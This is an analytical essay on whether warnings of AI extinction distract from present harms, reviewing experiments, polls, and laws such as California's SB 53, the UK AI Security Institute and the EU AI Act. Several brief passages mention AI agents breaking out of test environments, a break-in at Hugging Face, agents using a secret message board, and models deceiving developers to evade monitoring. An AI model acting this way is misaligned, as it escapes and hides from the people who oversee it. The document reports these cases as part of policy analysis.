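Critics usually make the distraction argument in a sentence or two of an interview or an opinion piece. Swoboda and colleagues collected such statements and rebuilt them as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

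For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. An effect supports the argument only if all three answers are yes.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could go to both kinds of problem |
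| Executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly; academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Unlikely; executives already had power and money | It could, but companies in many industries do this |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Unlikely; OpenAI allegedly tried to stop staff from warning regulators | Somewhat, if companies play down present harms |
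| Politicians write laws about future AI | Doubtful; recent measures covered deepfakes, bias and job loss | No; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". This is a fair judgment of the argument as critics have usually made it, because they seldom offer evidence that talk of extinction caused any of these things. But some of the answers in the table are weaker than this conclusion would require. ChatGPT explains the investment boom of 2023 better than warnings of extinction do, but fear of extinction contributed to the founding of OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, so the two explanations overlap. The governor's veto shows that he was not persuaded, but California's legislature had passed the bill.

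The evidence about what companies say is also dated, since it comes mainly from two 2024 news stories. In one, Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that the company cared about an immediate embarrassment. In the other, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees quiet about safety. Since then, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have publicly called for a slowdown. These calls are much clearer evidence that companies talk about future risks, but they don't show whether such talk distracts from present harms.

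The formal version is also too easy to refute, because it requires all four effects and fails if any one is missing. A real critic needs only one way for talk of extinction to distract people from present harms. The list leaves out the most direct way, in which someone reads about extinction and then cares less about a biased hiring tool. Melanie Mitchell's complaint about lost focus sounds much closer to this than to any of the four.

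Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of extinction could distract somewhat from present harms. A person worried about present harms might want developers to spend time removing biased and abusive material from training data, while a person worried about extinction might consider that useless. But they deny that more attention to one cause always means less for another.

Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause. The distraction argument is aimed at organisations like his. Readers can check the paper's logic themselves, so his affiliation matters mainly for the choice of examples. A different team might have looked harder for cases of distraction.

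### Attention and money in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on attention from Grunewald's 2023 review of what happened after extinction became a mainstream topic that spring. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose, and organisations that work on present harms kept raising money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and $1.1 million to the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

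These figures rule out a collapse in attention, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made people curious about almost everything to do with AI, so interest in bias could have risen, but less than it would have without the warnings. Grunewald tried to account for this with a statistical model and found that interest in extinction had no clear effect on most of the topics, but acknowledged that the model surely left out other causes. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up until 2024 or later.

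### Three experiments

An experiment can separate the effect of reading about extinction from background trends, because the researcher decides who reads about it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

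Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. They started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

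Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 that June with 4,800 Americans. Participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the change in these ratings associated with reading the extinction headlines.

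| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
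| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, about three would come out significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi therefore adjusted the p-values upwards.

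The headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. All but one of the other ratings rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if that belief had displaced concern about bias, misinformation or job losses.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the unadjusted value was well below it. Critics such as Jecker and her colleagues would also expect this rating to fall. Someone who had just read about the end of humanity might well think bias as likely as before but less serious.

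Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It had more participants, and each rated every statement rather than one chosen at random, which should make the averages more precise. The range calculated from its p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 among the Americans in that study is unlikely. Study 3 included no Britons, so it cannot rule out that they reacted differently. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their article's title.

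Some defenders of extinction warnings go further and argue that worries about AI are complements, meaning that more of one brings more of another. A person who learns a new reason to distrust AI may trust it less in general. Swoboda and colleagues find this plausible because AI could cause extinction in many ways, and people who think about those ways will come across other harms. In Study 1, extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18, which supports the idea. In Study 3, the change was again positive but no longer significant after adjustment. The evidence for complements is a little better than the evidence for distraction, but the +0.18 calls for the same caution as the −0.42, which did not replicate.

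Arvind Narayanan, whose view of AI as a normal technology gives him no reason to defend talk of superintelligence, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had already changed his mind more than a year earlier.

### What five headlines cannot show

The participants in these experiments read for a few minutes and answered straight away. Someone who hears about extinction every week for a year might react differently, losing interest in other harms or in AI altogether. All the fieldwork took place in the first half of 2024, two years before AI agents broke out of test environments. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, but people who join such a site may know more about technology than most.

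*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a longer exposure. It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard science book talk in March 2026, taken before and after they heard the arguments. The survey was meant to find out how views on existential risk changed and how high a priority people gave to reducing it, not whether they came to care less about jobs or bias.

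The rating scales are another weakness. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential risks and immediate harms about the same, although a catastrophe for humanity would presumably be worse than misinformation. The scale may therefore not be sensitive enough to detect one overshadowing the other. Participants could also rate every problem highly, because they never had to choose which one a government should deal with first. A person could keep rating bias as a serious harm but stop raising it with politicians, and the ratings would not show the change.

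Talk of extinction could also distract from present harms by displacing news coverage of them. This design could not detect that effect, because Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines and every participant in a group saw the same number on the same subject. In a newsroom, space and reporters' time are limited. If a story about extinction replaces one about content moderators in Nairobi, readers may be as willing to care about the moderators as before, but they will not hear about them. Testing this would mean counting what news organisations publish before and after a major warning, rather than asking readers for their opinions.

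### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did make people choose between messages, so nobody could rate them all highly. On 20 and 21 October 2025, it tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly picked messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scored well only if people preferred it to the others.

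Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk came last overall and were the worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. They did better among 18- to 24-year-olds but still came fourth.

With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the average considerably. Without a line about AI being "a good therapist", the mental health theme would have scored about zero instead of well below it. The existential-risk messages might also have scored higher if worded differently. But their low score fits a wider survey the team had run in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, yet 57%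 were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they struggle to respond to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI, but search data are consistent with the third. In their analysis, worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and Britain's AI Safety Summit, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

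If extinction is the theme least likely to move people, it is unlikely to make them less concerned about jobs. But the finding gives critics a different complaint, that a campaign that spends its advertising budget on extinction has less to spend on the harms people would act on. Extinction could therefore distract campaigners even if the public ignored them.

The message test came from people who themselves want to prevent catastrophe. Their plan reverses the distraction argument. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which governments could later use against extreme risks. They admit that this anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Their focus groups also revealed a problem with jobs, the most effective theme. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely thought of it as a political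 issue, and often believed it was up to them to retrain.

### Before and after September 2026

Unlike the experiments, the warnings of September 2026 brought weeks of news coverage that reached much of the public. If worries about AI compete with one another, concern about jobs and everyday harm should have fallen, or at least stopped growing, once extinction was in the news.

Many people took the warnings seriously. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a *Politico* poll from that month in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could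 threaten human survival.

It is harder to tell how much of this was new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Some of that rise must have come before Coxon's resignation. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, suggests the rise was continuing.

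The best comparison for everyday harm comes from Quinnipiac, which asked Americans the same question in March and September. In September, after three weeks of headlines about rogue AI, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The headlines had not made people less worried about everyday harm. When the September poll's respondents were asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

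Concern about jobs was already growing before September. In March, an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% the year before. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup published that figure a week after Coxon resigned, so it reflects the preceding year more than the effect of his warning.

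Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, used a survey of 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October to show a sharp rise in the share of Americans who were very concerned that people who want work cannot find it. The question was about the job market in general, and a weak market would worry people whatever they had read about AI. But the rise is evidence against the idea that the public is too preoccupied with extinction to think about work.

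Comparing results from different pollsters can be misleading. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, while an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October found that 64% did. The two organisations reach people in different ways, which alone could explain the seven-point gap. Nearly every other poll contradicts the alternative explanation, that people became calmer during the most alarming months of the debate.

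Even the Quinnipiac comparison lacks a control group, because nearly everyone was exposed to the warnings, so it can't show what people would have thought without them. Between March and September, Americans also learned about the summer's break-ins and saw AI improve. These events might have raised concern about everyday harm while talk of extinction lowered it, leaving the total unchanged. A large reduction should still have been visible, but a small one could have gone undetected.

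The October poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also asked what the government should treat as important. About 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Slightly fewer than half of Americans considered it that important to compete with China, which is the reason President Trump gives for not slowing down.

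## What laws and safety institutions cover and omit

Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, but the state laws on the most capable models cover weapons, crime and loss of control, not jobs or pay. Critics are right that this is an *omission*, a harm that the laws leave out. It is harder to show *displacement*, which happens only if lawmakers would have dealt with that harm had they not been occupied with extinction.

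### How a scenario becomes an agenda

A scenario is too vague for officials to act on, so they first turn it into a list of hazards. They then need a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of computing power, to decide which cases matter. Testing for the hazards requires an organisation with a budget and the right experts. Each step makes sense given the one before, but a harm missing from the list will probably be missing from the tests and the budget too.

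Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit was about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and much of its programme concerned misuse and loss of control. Its declaration warned of catastrophic harm but also mentioned bias and privacy. Before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most.

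The word "frontier" set a rough threshold by directing attention to a few companies' models and away from the simpler software that employers and councils were using. For the tests, the government turned a taskforce it had funded with £100 million into the AI Safety Institute. According to Meyer (2025), the institute was to study chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias. Its original remit therefore covered more than extinction, though bias was not the top priority.

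The institute hired people who could examine advanced models. An archived copy of the AI Security Institute's home page, made after it was renamed, advertises over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They are well placed to find out whether a model can break into a computer network. In 2026 the institute reported that the length of tasks models could complete alone in its narrow set of cyber tests was doubling every few months. Checking whether hiring software rejects too many disabled applicants requires different skills, as well as access to employers' records.

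This arrangement has worked well by its own standards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and 10 other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. That gives it an incentive to stick to questions the companies will help answer, although nobody has shown that it has avoided a question for that reason.

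### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. A new team would work with the Home Office on crime, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

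Kyle insisted the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But if bias was part of the remit in 2023, the government had at least narrowed what it publicly expected of the institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI.

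The government removed unfair treatment from the institute's agenda, such as a lender's software turning down applicants because of where they live. An employer or a public office can do this kind of harm without any criminal or foreign enemy, so it fits badly into an agenda about security. The institute did take on AI-enabled fraud and abuse images, which criminals already produce, so the change did not separate present harms from future ones.

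Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He mentioned its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for solutions to discrimination. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The government therefore kept loss of control on the institute's agenda when it removed bias.

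This is the most plausible example of displacement, because officials dropped a present harm from the institute's work on the grounds that other risks were more serious. Kyle answers that the institute was only one part of the government's work. That is true, but the challenge he cited, a single competition, was no substitute for an institute. It offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the taskforce behind the institute started with 250 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets one competition against a whole organisation and leaves out the equality and data protection regulators, which also deal with bias.

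The AI Security Institute's remit still extends beyond weapons. It lists research on cyberattacks, safeguards, alignment and the control of AI systems. It also lists research on how AI might influence people's opinions and how society can withstand AI's spread through critical sectors. A study of job losses could conceivably fit under the last of these. According to its government web page, the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In October 2026 it joined the National Cyber Security Centre in announcing the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Later that month, Taylor (2026) described the institute in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

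### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Britain's institute has no statutory basis, whereas California has put its list of hazards and its thresholds into a statute, SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legislature's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the legal definition includes all three.

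Under that definition, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
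- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow safety plans, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Developers of any size must report serious incidents and may not punish safety staff who raise concerns. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, so it would not help a content moderator who complained about working conditions. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

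New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced it with California's definition, almost word for word. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026 and also uses California's definition almost word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, beginning in 2028.

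Copying makes compliance easier for a company that operates in all three states, but it also spreads any gap in the original. Each state assigned the work to an agency suited to the hazards on the list. Illinois, like California, chose its emergency management agency. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services, which the large developers will fund. Emergency planners know how to respond to a chemical release, but nobody would expect them to investigate why a company has stopped hiring young people.

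These laws cover disasters far smaller than extinction, since one train crash could cause fifty serious injuries. They could be useful even to people who think superintelligence is a fantasy. But the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually, including Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Although both are existential risks in the broad sense, neither meets the legal definition of a catastrophic risk until a single incident causes enough damage.

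By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to reconsider what counts as catastrophic. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend any change, starting with their first annual reports in 2028 and 2029.

### Three cases under California's law

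In the first case, someone uses a frontier model to develop a nerve agent that could kill hundreds of people. In the second, a company replaces 2,000 call-centre workers with a chatbot. The third is the false report about a Chinese ship, except that this time the boarding goes ahead and 200 people die in the fighting that follows.

| Condition in SB 53 | Nerve agent | Call centre | False report |
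|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model contributes materially | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model does one of the three listed things | Yes, by helping with a weapon | No | No |
| An exception applies | Only if similar information is public | Not needed | Probably, for lawful federal activity |
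| Covered? | Yes | No | No |

The law covers the nerve agent because the legislature had this sort of case in mind, but small changes would take the case outside the definition. The developer would not be responsible for the risk if the same information were publicly available from a source other than an AI model. The law would also not cover a specialised drug-design system like the one in Urbina's experiment, since it is not a general-purpose model. Help with a powerful conventional bomb is not on the law's list.

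The call centre falls further short. If the workers earned $40,000 each, they would lose $80 million a year in total, and their lost wages would take more than 12 years to reach $1 billion. Expected wages are not normally property, so they would not normally count anyway. A larger company would not qualify either, because its chatbot could replace two million people without helping to build a weapon, doing anything that would be a crime if a person did it, or evading anyone's control.

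The false report is the most revealing case because it involves enough deaths to qualify, yet the law does not cover it. A chatbot that gives an analyst a wrong answer has not attacked anyone or escaped. People read the report, believed it and gave the orders. The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". That exception might not apply if the boarding broke international law, but the case would still not be covered because the model did none of the three things the law lists. California has little power over how American forces fight, so its legislature could not have closed this gap alone.

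Even people whose main fear is rogue AI have reason to be dissatisfied with SB 53. Fear of losing control of AI did much to inspire the law, but it may not require a company to report the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the clearest warnings so far. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' secret message board met those conditions.

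### The laws on hiring, credit and deepfakes

The European Union's AI Act covers present harms that SB 53 and the laws modelled on it leave out. It classes as "high-risk" many systems that screen job applicants, allocate tasks, monitor employees, assess creditworthiness or help the police evaluate evidence. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned some practices, including most software meant to read workers' emotions and the mass collection of online photographs to build face-recognition databases.

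The Act's history counts somewhat against the distraction argument. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, was almost entirely about such everyday uses. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models and kept the rules on hiring and credit. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) credits critics of present-day AI with influencing the Act. Even O'Sullivan, who thinks political attention in the United States, Britain and the EU is increasingly focused on speculative future systems, concedes that the Act tries to regulate present harms.

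The Act's timetable is less reassuring, because the rules reach the most powerful models more than two years before they reach an employer's screening software. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models, including extra ones for the most powerful, began to apply in August 2025. Most rules on high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the ones on hiring, credit and similar uses until December 2027. The Commission had argued for a delay because technical standards were late and businesses wanted lighter burdens, reasons that have more to do with Europe's competitiveness than with the risk of extinction.

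Even once the rules apply, an employer can meet every requirement for a high-risk system and still use AI to eliminate a department. The Act covers the use of software in hiring and managing workers, but not whether their jobs continue to exist.

Most American states have passed laws against some kinds of deepfake, usually sexual images or deceptive election material. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and it passed SB 315 on catastrophic risk six months later. ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states were considering bills on frontier models while others were working on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Some of these efforts have stalled. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by automated systems, then postponed it before it took effect.

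### California's governor in 2024 and 2025

Governor Gavin Newsom has both signed and vetoed bills on catastrophic AI risk and bills on current harms. In September 2024 he signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risk. Two weeks after that he vetoed SB 7, a bill about automated decisions at work.

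His decisions in 2025 look like displacement, since he approved a law about catastrophes and rejected protection for workers. In 2024 he did the opposite. His written reasons only partly explain the difference.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone was using them for important decisions. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Much of his argument resembles those made by critics of extinction talk. But SB 53, which he signed, has the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the law's findings, models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and might need another law.

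The more important change was to the bill's requirements. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as stricter. Besides letting the state sue, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports that Newsom set up a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn that advice into law.

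SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about their jobs, and would have barred employers from firing or disciplining anyone based on software alone. Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that such systems could harm workers, but he thought the notice requirement was too broad because it covered harmless tools, and he wanted to see first how well the state's new regulations worked. California's civil rights agency had rules in force against discriminatory hiring software, and its privacy agency had just completed rules on automated decisions. Neither set of rules included SB 7's simple ban on dismissal by software alone, so the veto left workers without that protection.

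Neither veto message used the risk of extinction to justify giving workers lower priority. Both vetoed bills would have imposed substantial duties on businesses, which strongly opposed them, while SB 53 mainly required disclosure. A governor who prefers narrow, low-cost rules might well have made all these decisions without caring much whether the harm was present or extreme. The deepfake bills fit this pattern because each dealt with a particular use. A federal judge struck down two of the election deepfake laws in 2025.

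### What 272 experts worry about

Leaving power and jobs out of laws would matter less if experts thought these were minor risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from many countries about 24 kinds of risk. They held three rounds in late 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

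Each expert chose the three risks that worried them most for the next five years, and there was no consensus about what matters most. If they had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5% of the votes. The leading answer, at 26.8%, received only about twice that.

| Top concern | Share of experts | Coverage in the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Partial |
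| Power centralisation | 23.5% | None |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | None, though many states restrict election deepfakes |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% | None |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Substantial |

The laws only partly cover the experts' leading concern, people deliberately using AI as a weapon. They mention cyberattacks, but only those that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model through each stage of an attack would fit the experts' category but probably not the legal definition, unless the model also did something else the definition lists.

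Power centralisation is the most obvious mismatch. Almost as many experts chose it as chose weapons, but the definition in all three laws omits it. California's SB 53 does include one modest measure elsewhere, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster could give universities an alternative to the big companies' data centres. Three representatives of workers' organisations would help draw up the plan. That part of the law depends on state funding.

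Saeri and colleagues also asked experts on each risk to estimate the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by late 2030. Assuming governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the average estimate was 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. Based on these estimates, jobs should be near the top of the AI governance agenda.

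The figures are less comparable than they look because the study classifies very different harms as catastrophic, such as unemployment that costs $100 billion but kills no one and an engineered disease that kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to measure. The estimates are also opinions rather than observed frequencies. However, the choice of top concerns did not depend on the severity scale, and power still ranked second among them.

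The experts considered the general public and people who use AI the most vulnerable, and gave the makers of general-purpose models and governments the most responsibility. This supports SB 53's basic approach of putting duties on developers, but not limiting those duties to three kinds of conduct. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues report that the bank did not influence the analysis.

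### Did talk of extinction cause the gaps?

Scholars of science and technology use the term *imaginary* for a shared picture of the future that institutions adopt and act on. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three influential texts, one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI could cause human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. They argue that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. MIRI proposes a worldwide halt, Andreessen free markets, and DAIR a transfer of power to the communities AI harms.

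Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, used a computing threshold to trigger regulation, which assumes that more computing power means more danger. This is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but it is weaker evidence that these ideas influenced policy, since a lawmaker could also choose a computing threshold simply because it is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviews to find out.

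The fate of Biden's executive order counts against a simple trade-off between addressing present risks and addressing extreme ones. O'Sullivan points out that the order mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its strictest duties for the most powerful models. President Trump revoked both parts in January 2025 and issued an order about American leadership in AI, which Oldenburg and Papyshev read as part of a narrative about a race between nations. If one framing displaced worker protection here, it was competition, which also displaced much of the work on catastrophic risk.

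Britain renamed its institute in the same few weeks and announced the change in a press release about economic growth, which makes it harder to blame talk of extinction for the loss of bias from the institute's remit. But the appeal to "the most serious risks" contributed to that loss, and people who worry about extinction had helped to make that way of ranking harms familiar. Economic aims and concern about extinction probably both played a part, but the published documents do not show how much each mattered.

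Institutions could also produce a *visibility gap*, in which officials know most about the hazards that someone already has to measure. SB 53 requires companies to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to report how many jobs their products replace or how much their contractors pay data workers. From 2027 California will publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, which legislators can use to improve the law. They will have to look elsewhere for evidence about call centre jobs. This could make the law's omissions last even if nobody intended them, although payroll studies and unemployment records provide some of the missing evidence.

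Research by AI companies may have a similar imbalance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies' research focused increasingly on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems that appear once people use a system, such as bias. This shift over time is closer to displacement than a gap in a single law is. But alignment and testing also help a company sell a more reliable product, so a company with no interest in extinction might have made the same shift. The study counted papers and did not examine why they were written.
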